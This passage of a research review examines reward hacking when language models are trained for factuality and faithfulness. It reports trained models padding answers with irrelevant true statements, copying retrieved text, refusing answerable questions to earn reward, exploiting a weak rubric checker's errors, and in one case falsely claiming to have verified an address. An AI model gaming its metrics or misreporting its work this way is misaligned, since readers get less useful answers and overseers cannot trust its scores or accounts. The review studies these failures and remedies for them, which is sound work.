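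This change is oddly large given how small λ was. For an answer with 30 supported claims out of 40, one more supported claim already raises the smoothed precision by 0.0064, while the detail term adds only 0.0003, about a twentieth as much. Each setting has a single set of results, so some of the difference between these two rows may be ordinary variation between training runs.

The main model was trained with the judge's verdict in place of the detail term. Its win rate was 10.9 points higher than with training on precision alone, and its losses were small, at least by these measures: 1.6 points of precision and one supported claim per answer.

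With all three terms and λ = 0.01, the model made 13% more supported claims than the main model, and its win rate stayed just above 50%. Chen and colleagues consider this a reasonable choice for users who want more detail. At λ = 0.1, supported claims reached 44.2, or 88% more than the base model's, but the win rate fell to 45.7%. Under these weights, the added detail raises the model's reward more than the lower win rate reduces it. Going from 29.0 to 44.2 supported claims adds roughly 0.041 through the detail term. If the training judge's approval fell by as much as GPT-4o's did, from 54.4% to 45.7%, that reduced the reward by only about 0.009.

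These rows also help explain why DPO did so badly. Chen and colleagues credit the main model's higher win rate to both online training and the fuller reward. Their DPO pairs reflected precision alone, so the fairer comparison is with the GRPO model trained on precision alone, which had a win rate of 43.5%, compared with 37.8% for DPO. About a third of the 16.6-point gap between DPO and the main model therefore came with the change of training method, and the rest came with the judge. Online training did less damage here than offline training on the same kind of signal, even though it gives a model more chances to find flaws in a metric.

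The main model's win rate is probably slightly inflated, because Chen and colleagues compared the settings on the same six benchmarks they used for their main result.

### Why irrelevant claims raise precision

A simple calculation shows which claims the first term encourages. Take an answer with S supported claims out of T, to which the model could add one more claim with probability p of being supported. On average, the addition raises the smoothed precision if

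(S + p)/(T + 2) > S/(T + 1), which simplifies to p > S/(T + 1).

A claim is worth adding only if it is more likely to pass than the answer's current score. That threshold is about 0.50 for an average answer from the base model and about 0.71 for one from the main model, so a specific detail with a 60% chance of being right helps the base model's answer and hurts the main model's. A general statement that is almost certain to be true is worth adding at any stage, whatever the question was. Training on precision therefore removes risky details and adds safe generalities, and it becomes stricter about the details as scores rise. In the reward that Kang and colleagues used, by contrast, the threshold stayed at 0.6 throughout.

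The reply about Leon Wildes, which Chen and colleagues saw in an early experiment, illustrates this for a model that knows almost nothing about its subject. Suppose the model knows only that Wildes is an immigration attorney. The scores below for three possible answers are based on invented counts.

| Answer | Supported / total | Plain precision | Smoothed precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| His profession and nothing else | 1 / 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
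| His profession and nine guesses, two of them right | 3 / 10 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| His profession and 30 true claims about immigration law | 31 / 31 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

Under plain precision, the honest short answer ties with the padded one. Smoothing, which is meant to stop a model from saying too little, puts the padded answer far ahead. The judge's approval can't reverse this, since at μ = 0.1 it would raise the short answer's score to 0.60 at most. The judge can change the order of two answers only if their smoothed precision differs by less than 0.1. Long answers to ordinary questions are often that close. With 40 claims each, an answer with 28 supported claims would beat one with 31 if the judge approved only the first. On obscure subjects the gap can be much wider, so a padded answer may win even if the judge approves only the short one.

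The results on Factory-Hard, a set of difficult questions that people have verified, suggest that some did survive. The main model's supported claims rose from 7.8 to 20.2 per answer. DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, produced 10.9, at less than half the precision. The main model has 8 billion parameters, and its training rewarded answers but supplied no new texts to learn from, so it is unlikely to have known nearly twice as many relevant facts about these subjects. Reasoning may have helped it recall more, but the model after supervised fine-tuning also reasoned before answering and produced only 7.1 supported claims. True statements on the general topic would explain the increase more easily. Factory-Hard is also the only benchmark where the main model won less than half of its comparisons, but 47.1% is too close to half to add much evidence.

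Chen and colleagues print a pair of answers that shows both real improvement and padding. Asked about the Bellevue Hospital Center in New York, the base model gave a precise but invented number of emergency visits per year and listed the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine as one of the hospital's psychiatrists. The trained model described the emergency department only as among the busiest in the city, named no staff, and added the hospital's correct address. But it gave the founding date twice and included remarks that would fit almost any large hospital, such as its "critical role" in the COVID-19 pandemic. Its reasoning also included a claim that it had verified the address before, although the model had no search tool.

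### How far the evaluation was independent

Switching from Llama-3.3-70B to VeriScore's original models for the final evaluation was a meaningful change because a new extractor can alter the list of claims considerably. When Song and colleagues compared 300 pairs of claims from their extractor and GPT-4, only 43.7% matched exactly. The new checker was reasonably accurate, with an F1 score of 0.841 against human labels.

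The rest of the method stayed the same, so the errors of the two scores have a large covariance, in the terms of Gao and colleagues' toy model. The evaluation therefore overstates the gain by an unknown amount.

Song and colleagues describe one error that both scores share. They examined 80 claims from GPT-4o's answers, half of which VeriScore had marked as supported. The supported claims were encyclopaedic, and the search results often stated them in similar words. No direct evidence contradicted the unsupported claims. Many connected two facts that the search results mentioned only separately, such as the claim that Japanese people knew tigers as stuffed animals before the Meiji era. Others summed up a person's achievements or a historical development, which no single snippet would confirm. VeriScore therefore rewards a model for avoiding explanations and connections, even true ones. Replacing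 the checker would not remove this incentive, because the search results would still lack the evidence.

The win rate is independent of VeriScore, but it is only partly held out for the main model. The judge used in training compared each answer with one by the base model, and GPT-4o made the same kind of comparison in the evaluation. The prompts and judging models differed, so the 54.4% win rate shows that the model learned more than how to win comparisons judged by Llama-3.1-8B. The win rate is fully held out for the DPO model and the two GRPO models trained without the judge, and all three lost more comparisons than they won.

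Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their study has no human validation, which they attribute to cost, and that the model may have adapted to the quirks of VeriScore. At Min and colleagues' rate of $4 per answer, checking 100 answers each from the base model and the main model would cost $800. Longer answers would cost more, but even several times that amount seems small beside the cost of a training run that used 72 Nvidia H100 processors, including those that ran VeriScore. The raters would also have to mark which claims answer the question, which Tian and colleagues' raters did not do.

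## All-or-nothing rewards and stronger checkers

A model trained on VeriScore can raise its score with safe statements that have little to do with the question. Developers have tried to fix this without human raters, either by changing the reward so that extra statements earn nothing or by using a more accurate checker.

### One point or none

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* proposes a reward called Binary RAR (retrieval-augmented reward). An answer scores 1 if the retrieved documents contradict nothing in it, and 0 otherwise. The researchers took their training prompts from real conversations with OpenAI's models, searched Google in advance, and stored up to ten web pages per prompt. During training, a program selects the eight passages most relevant to the answer. Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, then checks the whole answer at once for contradictions with those passages.

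Padding can't raise such a reward. Suppose claim i escapes contradiction with probability qᵢ, independently of the other claims. The expected reward for an answer with T claims is then

q₁ · q₂ · … · q_T

and every further claim multiplies it by a number no greater than 1. A reply that gives Leon Wildes's profession and nothing else scores 1, and so does a reply that adds 30 true claims about immigration law. Binary RAR takes away the reward for padding, but it doesn't penalise padding either.

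It can reward saying very little. Leaving out a claim never lowers the score, so vague answers are safe, and "I don't know" always scores 1. If each claim passes with probability 0.97, an answer with 10 claims scores 1 in 74% of cases, and an answer with 30 claims in only 40%. Only the KL penalty gives the model a reason to keep answering in detail. By the formula that Aouad and colleagues give for the optimum, training multiplies the probability of every passing answer by the same factor, so any two passing answers keep the odds they had in the base model. A continuous score keeps moving probability between answers that are all acceptable. (When the researchers made the penalty too weak, the model did learn to write short, uninformative answers.)

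Binary RAR checks only for contradictions, so it passes claims that the search results neither support nor contradict, which VeriScore would fail. A model could therefore invent details that no document mentions and still earn full reward.

### Fewer errors and about as many correct claims

The researchers trained two Qwen3 models with GRPO, and the table shows results for the 8-billion-parameter model. The hallucination rate on Biography and WildHallucination, which ask for long answers, is the share of claims that the evidence doesn't support. On PopQA and GPQA, which ask short questions, it is the share of questions the model gets wrong when it may also decline to answer. In AlpacaEval, GPT-4.1 compares the model's answers to everyday requests with another model's, and the score is adjusted for length.

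| Training | Biography | WildHallucination | PopQA | GPQA | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 76.2 | 47.6 | 71.2 | 50.0 | 54.7 |
| DPO on VeriScore pairs | 66.9 | 39.8 | 65.2 | 49.1 | 53.0 |
| GRPO, language model as judge | 80.4 | 50.3 | 68.8 | 48.0 | 55.0 |
| GRPO, VeriScore | 51.7 | 29.5 | 43.6 | 41.1 | 42.2 |
| GRPO, Binary RAR | 45.8 | 29.2 | 26.8 | 28.3 | 53.9 |

The paper's introduction reports that hallucination fell from 76.2% to 45.8% on Biography alone. The results section gives the average for Biography and WildHallucination, which fell from 61.9% to 37.5%.

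The model did not invent uncheckable details. The evaluation counts unsupported claims as errors, so it would have caught them. The model also remained informative. Its biographies shrank from 30.0 claims to 13.6, but nearly all the lost claims were wrong, and the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6.

On short questions, most of the improvement came from declining to answer, which the trained model did on 55.2% of PopQA questions. Its share of correct answers fell from about 20% to 18%, while its share of wrong ones fell by 44 points. A model that always declined would have a hallucination rate of zero, so the small loss of correct answers matters as much as the large drop in wrong ones. When the researchers made the trained model guess, it was as accurate as before (20.6% against 20.2%), so training had not erased the answers.

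### How fair the comparison was

AlpacaEval scores fell by 0.8 points with Binary RAR and by 12.5 points with VeriScore, which the paper reports as relative drops of 1.4% and 22.8%. The gap was smaller for the 4-billion-parameter model, whose score rose from 41.7 to 43.0 with Binary RAR and fell to 38.4 with VeriScore.

Two details of the set-up make the 22.8% hard to interpret. First, the researchers' rule was to stop training once any general benchmark fell by more than 10%. They stopped the VeriScore run after 1,000 steps instead of the usual 2,000, but the model they report is still far past the 10% limit. Second, the VeriScore reward seems to have been the claim score alone. Chen and colleagues had already found that such a reward makes answers worse, and had added a judge's verdict to prevent this. *Train for Truth* therefore shows that Binary RAR does less damage than a plain VeriScore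 reward, but it does not show that Binary RAR beats the version Chen and colleagues recommend.

The factuality comparison is more convincing, because if anything it favoured VeriScore. In the evaluation of long answers, GPT-4.1 extracts claims and GPT-4.1-mini checks each one against retrieved passages. The Binary RAR reward uses a different model, extracts no claims and ignores missing evidence, so it differs from the evaluation in several ways. The VeriScore reward used the same prompts as the evaluation for extracting and checking claims, so any errors they share should have helped the VeriScore-trained model. Yet the model trained with Binary RAR still had the lower rate, clearly on Biography and barely on WildHallucination. No people rated any of the answers.

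### How continuous scores go wrong

In the paper's case studies, the VeriScore-trained model added correct but irrelevant information and made trivially true general statements where the Binary RAR model gave details. A language model that scored overall quality from 0 to 10 raised one answer's score by only 0.1 after the researchers corrected the answer's factual error. Training with this kind of judge increased the average hallucination rate for long answers from 61.9% to 65.4%.

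Binary RAR differs from VeriScore in several respects, so the researchers also tried three rewards that lie between the two:

- A pass for any answer with a VeriScore of at least 0.5 still led to worse answers. Padding can still work here, since an answer with 12 supported claims out of 30 passes once it has six more true statements (18 out of 36).
- The share of claims that no document contradicts led the model to write correct but less relevant statements, which dilute any contradicted claim.
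- A factuality rating from 0 to 10, given by the same checker that Binary RAR uses, led the model to adopt whatever style the checker preferred.

Using a yes-or-no score, looking only for contradictions, or reading the answer as a whole was therefore not enough on its own. Binary RAR does all three, and a single contradiction fails an answer.

### A re-run by other researchers

In *Only Say What You Know*, a separate group at Peking University and Microsoft tested both rewards. Their VeriScore reward included the terms for detail and relevance. The table shows average F1@K over five benchmarks, with GPT-5 running VeriScore.

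| Model | Base model | VeriScore reward | Binary RAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.6 | 59.9 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.6 | 65.2 | 65.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.5 | 69.2 | 68.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.5 | 68.0 | 68.1 |

The two rewards produced scores within 0.7 points of each other on every model, and neither improved the two smaller Qwen models much. The small gains are hard to reconcile with the earlier result for Qwen3-8B. With K = 20, going from 8.8 correct claims out of 30 to 8.6 out of 13.6 would raise F1@K from about 0.35 to 0.51, but in the re-run, Qwen3-8B's score on biographies rose only from 39.9 to 40.1.

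The re-run model evidently did not learn the same behaviour. The researchers may have tuned both rewards less carefully because they used them as baselines for their own method. Either way, the large gain from Binary RAR has not yet been easy to reproduce.

Their own method labels each step of the model's reasoning as reliable or unreliable according to VeriScore. GPT-5 then rewrites the answer using only the reliable steps, and the model learns to imitate the rewritten answer. Llama-3.1-8B reached 71.8 and Qwen3-8B reached 69.1. But VeriScore was used for both the labels and the test, and GPT-5 both wrote the training answers and ran the evaluation, so these scores are weak evidence that the gain carries over.

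### A reward without retrieval

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, moved the search for evidence to before training. For each question, the base model writes eight answers, and a checker compares their claims with Wikipedia. The supported claims, without duplicates and minor points, become a checklist for that question. The supported and refuted claims also serve to train a small model that estimates whether a claim is true without looking anything up. The main part of the reward is

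κ · C/(C + X + M) + γ · C/(C + X) + μ · (average estimated truth of the answer's claims)

where C, X and M are the numbers of checklist items that the answer states correctly, contradicts and leaves out. The weights κ, γ and μ add up to 1. Smaller terms cover length, format and general quality. If an answer states 10 of 20 items correctly, contradicts 2 and omits 8, the κ term's fraction is 0.50 and the γ term's is 0.83. Omissions lower the reward, and irrelevant statements earn nothing from the checklist, though they can still raise the average truth estimate.

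The method, KLCF, requires a one-off preparation of 20 hours, then takes about 127 seconds per training step to compute rewards, compared with 1,056 for a FActScore reward. The table shows the effect of the weights on Qwen2.5-14B. Win rates are against the base model, and all figures are percentages.

| Reward | FActScore | Recall, LongWiki | Precision, LongFact | Win rate, LongFact | Win rate, Factory |
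|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 46.8 | 66.1 | 68.5 | – | – |
| Checklist only | 48.8 | 67.8 | 67.2 | 95.0 | 81.5 |
| Both (κ = γ = 1/4, μ = 1/2) | 61.2 | 68.1 | 70.4 | 94.6 | 65.5 |
| Truth estimate only | 69.6 | 36.9 | 79.3 | 36.8 | 15.3 |

The gains held when claims were checked against retrieved evidence. With both parts of the reward, precision rose on all four benchmarks. It rose by 14.4 points on FActScore, which relies on Wikipedia as the checklists do, but by only 1.9 on LongFact. Training the same base model directly on FActScore brought it to just 54.8, so here the indirect reward worked better.

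Using only the truth estimate as the reward gave the best precision but the worst answers. It raised FActScore by nearly 23 points, but it cut LongWiki recall almost in half, and the model lost most of its comparisons. Someone choosing by FActScore would still have picked this model. The balanced reward's 94.6% win rate should be read with some caution, because the opponent was a model without instruction training, prompted with ten examples.

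### A weak and a strong checker

The other remedy keeps the reward as it is and improves the checker. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) tested it on questions in medicine and science. Each question comes with its own rubric of weighted criteria. A checker decides which criteria the answer meets, and the reward is their share of the total weight. The rubrics cover completeness, safety advice and clear style as well as factuality, so the results apply to factuality metrics only by analogy.

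Researchers at Scale AI trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO, using either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the checker. A panel of three other models, each either newer or from a different developer (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6), then graded the same answers with the same rubrics. The panel gave credit for a criterion only when all three models agreed that the answer met it.

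Mahmoud and colleagues tracked reward hacking by examining, every 25 training steps, the criteria that the training checker had newly credited. The *exploitation rate* is the weighted share of these criteria that all three panel members rejected.

| | GPT-4o-mini, medicine | GPT-4o-mini, science | GPT-OSS-120B, medicine | GPT-OSS-120B, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with panel before training | 82.9% | 75.8% | 92.1% | 92.1% |
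| Criteria credited against the panel's majority | 10.3% | 19.8% | 4.8% | 5.5% |
| Exploitation rate during training | 39% → 65% | 63% → 75% | 15–21% | 19–28% |

With the weak checker, the training reward rose until the end or close to it, but the panel's score peaked earlier and then fell slightly. In medicine, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then fell to 0.36 by step 450. In science, it rose from 0.30 to 0.36 and ended at 0.35. The paper plots the training reward without printing its values, so the exploitation rate is the best available measure of the gap between the reward and the panel's score. With the strong checker, the two stayed close together. Larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed the same rise in exploitation under GPT-4o-mini.

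A rising exploitation rate doesn't by itself prove that the model got better at fooling the checker, because once real improvements run out, the checker's mistakes make up more of what it newly credits. Scores on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by doctors, give more direct evidence of harm. With the weak checker, the score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277. (The paper reports this as a loss of 25% of the gain, but its own figures give 19%.) With the strong checker, the score reached 0.319 and ended at 0.316. This rise and fall is the overoptimisation curve that Gao and colleagues described, and the strong checker seems to have made the peak come much later. Each setting had only one training run.

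The two checkers made the same kinds of mistakes, but GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many. They accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion (36% of cases), credited a statement that the answer only implied (35%), or accepted something that was only on the same topic (29%).

The panel is only a stand-in for experts. On a separate set of GPT-4 answers, Mahmoud and colleagues compared each model's verdicts with those of medical and science experts. Panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3 on macro-F1, an average of accuracy measures for passes and fails. GPT-OSS-120B, the strong checker, scored just over 80, about the same as the panel members, while GPT-4o-mini, the weak one, scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science. A gap of a few points can therefore make a large difference once a model trains against the checker.

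Mahmoud and colleagues also found a way to decide, without a panel, when to stop training. The model writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and a program measures how much the probability the model assigns to those answers drops when the rubric is removed. This drop shrinks as the model learns to meet the criteria without seeing the rubric. Within each training run, it followed the panel's score closely (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97), and it stopped shrinking within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score.

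### Errors that the rubric does not count

The same three panel models also compared the trained model with its base model without seeing a rubric. For the medical model trained with the strong checker, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubric, but the base model on 78.4% when it didn't. On a scale from 1 to 7, completeness rose from 4.56 to 5.63, while factual correctness fell from 4.85 to 4.00 and conciseness from 5.71 to 2.80. Overall quality fell less with the strong checker than with the weak one, by 0.95 points rather than 2.26 in medicine and by 0.31 rather than 1.65 in science.

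A plausible explanation is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewards an answer for including something, such as a particular fact or a disclaimer, while only 3.6% depends on the answer being free of errors. The model met more of the inclusion criteria by writing answers nearly three times as long. It included 60.4% of the required safety disclaimers, up from 25.6%.

Factual correctness may have fallen because the answers got longer, rather than because a larger share of their claims was wrong. The judges' scale counts errors, with 5 for one or two wrong claims and 3 for three or four, so a longer answer scores lower even at the same error rate. The judges were also told to rank a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer. Across training, answers that met more criteria contained more incorrect claims, but their error rate was no higher. A metric of factual precision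 might have shown no decline, although a patient reading the longer answer would see more false statements.

Several groups have since worked on the rubrics and the training process instead of the checker. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a judge known biases to see when a model starts to exploit them. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes training that leaves out a random part of the rubric at each step, which makes it harder for a model to fit a fixed set of criteria. *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes repairing faulty criteria before training begins.

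## Answers written from retrieved passages

A stronger checker stops a model from earning reward for claims that the evidence doesn't support, but the model can still earn reward for supported sentences that are of little use to the reader. The clearest example is a sentence copied from the source, which the source nearly always supports. Copying probably explained only a small part of T5's gain on summaries, but it matters much more in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), where a program searches for passages on a question and a model writes the answer from them.

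In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) studied the usual faithfulness reward for answers written from retrieved passages, which is the share of an answer's sentences that the passages support. Their checker, Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, counts a sentence as supported if it estimates at least a 0.5 probability that the passages support it.

### How copying raises the reward

Pham and colleagues treat a word as copied if it belongs to a run of five words that also occurs in the passages. A sentence is copied if at least half of its words are, and self-written otherwise. Let ρ be the share of an answer's sentences that are copied, s_c the share of the copied sentences that the checker accepts, and s_a the same share for the self-written ones. The reward is the weighted average of the two:

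R = ρ · s_c + (1 − ρ) · s_a = s_a + ρ(s_c − s_a)

If s_a is 0.80 and s_c is 0.95, raising ρ from 0.4 to 0.7 increases the reward from 0.860 to 0.905, although the sentences the model writes itself are no more reliable than before.

The gap between s_c and s_a exists before any training. On ASQA, a set of factual questions that call for long answers, the checker rejected 15.3% of the sentences Qwen3.5-9B wrote itself and 4.2% of those it copied. In RAGTruth, another set of answers written from passages, human annotators found errors in 12.2% of the self-written sentences and 1.9% of the copied ones.

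Whether copying is a fault depends on what readers want. In *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations*, Long, Wu and colleagues (2025) saw the same pattern in RAGTruth and concluded that models should copy more. A quotation is its own evidence, which is valuable in fields such as medicine. They filtered candidate answers for faithfulness, relevance and fluency, then used DPO to train models to prefer heavily copied ones. On FaithEval, a test whose passages contradict what models have learned, their version of Llama-3-8B answered 92.8% of questions correctly, compared with 80.2% for the best rival method. The plain faithfulness reward has no filter for relevance or fluency, so it doesn't ensure that the copied text answers the question.

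### Five ways to train on the same reward

Pham and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on 3,689 questions from ASQA and RAGTruth. They ran GRPO with no KL penalty, with a KL penalty, and with both a KL penalty and a penalty on copied words. They also trained two models with DPO, the second using only pairs in which both answers copied about the same amount.

The table shows the results on ASQA. The held-out checker, MiniCheck-Flan-T5, scores only the self-written sentences. A sentence is empty if the reward's checker accepts it with the question alone as evidence. An example is "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song. Exact match is the share of ASQA's reference answers that appear in the text. All figures are percentages except length, which is in words.

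| Training | Reward | Held-out checker | Copied words | Length | Empty sentences | Refusals | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 87.1 | 82.5 | 38.8 | 74 | 21.5 | 6.1 | 45.5 |
| GRPO | 98.9 | 96.1 | 72.8 | 14 | 18.1 | 0.0 | 27.6 |
| GRPO, KL penalty | 92.3 | 87.7 | 39.2 | 60 | 28.5 | 14.7 | 41.8 |
| GRPO, KL and copy penalties | 92.0 | 94.3 | 11.8 | 37 | 67.4 | 64.5 | 20.2 |
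| DPO | 94.6 | 91.0 | 53.4 | 56 | 16.9 | 1.7 | 41.8 |
| DPO, equal copying in pairs | 90.4 | 85.8 | 44.9 | 60 | 21.5 | 6.1 | 43.8 |

The held-out checker rated all five trained models above the base model, but exact match fell for all five. Relying on a second checker to confirm the gain would have misled a developer every time. The two checkers come from the same family, but the larger problem is that both score only the sentences a model writes itself. After plain GRPO, 81.0% of answers contained no such sentences, so the 96.1% covers only the few sentences the model still wrote.

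Copying alone can't explain the whole rise in reward, because at the base model's rates an answer of only copied sentences would average about 0.958, and plain GRPO reached 0.989. The rest of the rise presumably came from shortening answers to the one sentence most likely to pass. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) likewise found, on 50 questions, that short answers had higher faithfulness scores simply because they contained fewer claims to check.

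Llama-3.1-8B learned a different way to raise the reward. Plain GRPO cut its share of copied words from 45.5% to 4.6%, and its most frequent sentences became "A film was made" and "A song was released". The reward and the held-out checker's score both reached 99.8, while exact match fell from 35.2% to 0.5%.

### What the penalties changed

The KL penalty kept copying at the base model's level, but refusals more than doubled and answers became shorter and emptier. The copy penalty subtracted 0.071 times the share of copied words from the reward. Pham and colleagues chose this weight so that a copied sentence would earn no more than a self-written one. With this penalty, copying fell to 11.8%, and the model declined nearly two thirds of the questions. A typical refusal was one sentence stating that the passages did not contain the answer. It contained no copied words, and the checker must have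 accepted most of these refusals for the average reward to reach 92.0. Many of the empty sentences in the copy-penalty row are probably refusals.

Pham and colleagues used a language model, Gemma-4-31B, to judge whether the passages answered the questions that the trained models declined. Across all the models and datasets they tested, it judged that the passages did not answer the question in 79.0% of the KL-penalised models' refusals, so the extra refusals under the KL penalty are not simply reward hacking. The evidence of reward hacking is much clearer for the copy penalty, where 47.2% of refusals were on questions that the passages answered at least in part.

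DPO also increased copying, though the increase was smaller when neither answer in a training pair copied noticeably more than the other.

### When a KL penalty fails

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a KL penalty can fail completely when the reward's error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than any exponential as the error grows.

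Suppose the base model's answers score above t with probability 1/t³. A trained model could write such answers with probability 1/t and otherwise behave as before. This raises its average score by about 1 or more, because one answer in t scores above t. Its KL divergence from the base model is only about (1/t) · log(t²), which is 0.014 for t = 1,000 and 0.00003 for t = 1,000,000. The model can therefore raise its score with almost no KL divergence, and if the high scores come from errors in the metric, its answers are no better than before.

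If the error and the true quality are independent and both light-tailed, and true quality has no upper limit, weakening the penalty instead raises true quality without limit.

The heavy-tailed case doesn't apply to the faithfulness reward, because a share of sentences can't exceed 1, and Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents this kind of failure. The independence condition is more relevant, because the faithfulness reward overrates answers most when they are short, empty or refusals, so its error depends on quality. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which such dependence is enough to stop choosing by score from improving quality. True quality is normally distributed, and the reward has a large random error for answers of middling quality and none for the rest, so the very highest scores go to middling answers whose errors happen to be large and positive. The two open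 reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined seemed to have light tails, so they suspect that this kind of dependence explains the falls in quality that Gao and colleagues observed.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, give a more general argument that applies when rewards are 0 or 1. Suppose a checker accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones. The prompts, answers and verdicts recorded during training would look the same whichever of the accepted answers were wrong. An adjustment based only on that record may make wrong answers less likely in one case, but it would make correct answers less likely if the labels were reversed. A KL penalty uses only the model and the reward, so it can't guarantee fewer wrong answers without a loss of correct ones. Doing better requires outside information about which accepted answers are wrong, and Moya and colleagues get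 this information by auditing some of the accepted answers.

Pham and colleagues set the weight of the KL penalty to 0.04. By Aouad and colleagues' formula, training then multiplies the odds of an answer that scores 1 over one that scores 0.87 by about 26. But as with Binary RAR, two answers that both score 1 keep their original odds relative to each other, even if one is a refusal and the other a good explanation. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes an experiment in which a stronger KL penalty lowered accuracy from 0.978 to 0.821, because it held the model to the base model's mix of right and wrong answers among those that were accepted.

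KL penalties can still be useful. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) found that they work fairly well with learned reward models, though another method did better. They also seem to have kept the larger T5 models from shortening their summaries, which those models were unlikely to do before training. Qwen already copied 39% of its words and declined 6% of questions, so a KL penalty did little to discourage either habit.

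### Credit for single sentences

GRPO gives every word in an answer the same advantage, so good sentences raise the advantage of any copied sentence in the same answer. In answers sampled from the base models, plain GRPO would have reinforced 72.0% of the copied sentences whose probability it changed, only slightly below the 75.5% for supported, informative sentences that the models wrote themselves.

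Pham and colleagues' remedy, Authored-Sentence Credit (ASC), scores each sentence separately. A copied sentence earns 0, and so does an empty one. Any other sentence earns

max(0, 1 − log p / log 0.5)

where p is the checker's probability that the passages support it. This is 0 at p = 0.5, 0.49 at p = 0.7, 0.85 at p = 0.9 and 1 at p = 1. The advantage of a sentence is its credit minus the average over all sentences in the sampled answers, divided by the standard deviation.

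For example, suppose two answers have three sentences each, two of which are self-written and supported. The third sentence is copied in answer A and unsupported in answer B. The faithfulness reward is 1 for A and 2/3 for B. If the checker is certain of every verdict, the advantages are as follows.

| Sentence | GRPO | ASC |
|---|---|---|
| Two good sentences in A | +1.00 | +0.71 |
| Copied sentence in A | +1.00 | −1.41 |
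| Two good sentences in B | −1.00 | +0.71 |
| Unsupported sentence in B | −1.00 | −1.41 |

GRPO makes the copied sentence more likely and B's two good sentences less likely. ASC reinforces all four good sentences equally and does not reinforce a refusal that the checker marks as empty or unsupported. In Moya and colleagues' terms, the outside information is the developers' judgement that copied and empty sentences are worthless.

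### Results on other checkers and datasets

Pham and colleagues trained four models with ASC, again with a KL penalty, and tested them on five datasets. Three of these (ClapNQ, ELI5 and ExpertQA) were not used in training. They used Gemma-4-31B to measure the error rate, the share of self-written sentences that the passages don't support, and MiniCheck-Flan-T5 to count the supported ones. The table gives averages over the five datasets before and after training.

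| Model | Error rate, % | Supported self-written sentences per answer | Copied words, % | Refusals, % | Length, words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 4.7 → 2.9 | 2.2 → 3.0 | 28.1 → 22.2 | 4.9 → 0.2 | 97 → 109 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 7.0 → 5.4 | 2.2 → 3.0 | 29.8 → 24.0 | 5.3 → 1.0 | 104 → 111 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.9 → 10.9 | 1.1 → 1.6 | 38.0 → 24.8 | 4.7 → 0.7 | 50 → 55 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 24.9 → 16.1 | 0.9 → 1.6 | 40.3 → 24.5 | 4.3 → 2.5 | 53 → 56 |

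The error rate fell in all 20 combinations of model and dataset, by a median of 38%. It fell slightly more on the three new datasets (38%) than on the two used in training (32%), so the gains were not limited to the training questions. MiniCheck-Flan-T5 also accepted a larger share of self-written sentences in all 20 combinations, and AlignScore did so in 19.

The evidence for ASC is that the error rate fell while the models wrote more of their own text, copied less and refused less. Other training methods reached similar or lower error rates without all of these improvements. With GRPO and a KL penalty, Qwen3.5-4B had an error rate of 3.1%, compared with 5.4% with ASC, but it declined 43.9% of questions. A simpler reward for each supported sentence, without the tests for copying and emptiness, brought Llama-3.1-8B's error rate to 10.7%, about the same as with ASC, but the model copied more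 than before and wrote no more supported sentences of its own.

The changes in the table are more informative than the levels, which also depend on an unusually low cut-off. Gemma estimates the probability that a sentence is supported, and Pham and colleagues counted a sentence as an error only when this probability was below 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. They chose the cut-off on one half of the human labels in RAGTruth, and on the other half the verdicts had a balanced accuracy of 0.81, compared with 0.75 for the checker used for the reward. But Gemma gave a probability below 0.001 to 46% of sentences, so a more ordinary cut-off would produce far higher error rates.

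### Judging whole answers

Gemma and a second model, Mistral-Small-3.2-24B, were given the passages and compared whole answers. Pham and colleagues told them to weigh errors heavily and to treat copying as neither good nor bad. The table gives each method's average reward over the 20 combinations and its win rate against the base model, counting ties as half a win.

| Training | Faithfulness reward | Win rate, Gemma | Win rate, Mistral |
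|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 83.5 | – | – |
| GRPO, KL penalty | 92.7 | 43.6% | 43.4% |
| GRPO, KL and copy penalties | 90.2 | 34.8% | 30.8% |
| Reward for each supported sentence | 92.2 | 49.5% | 48.0% |
| ASC | 90.6 | 51.0% | 49.1% |

ASC only tied with the base model, even though its answers had fewer errors and more supported content. This may be partly because ASC does not test for relevance. When asked for the tax rate on lottery winnings in California, the trained Qwen3.5-4B gave the tax rules and then added that jackpot winners can choose between a single payment and 30 annual ones. The added sentence is supported and in the model's own words, but it is irrelevant, much like the padding that VeriScore encourages.

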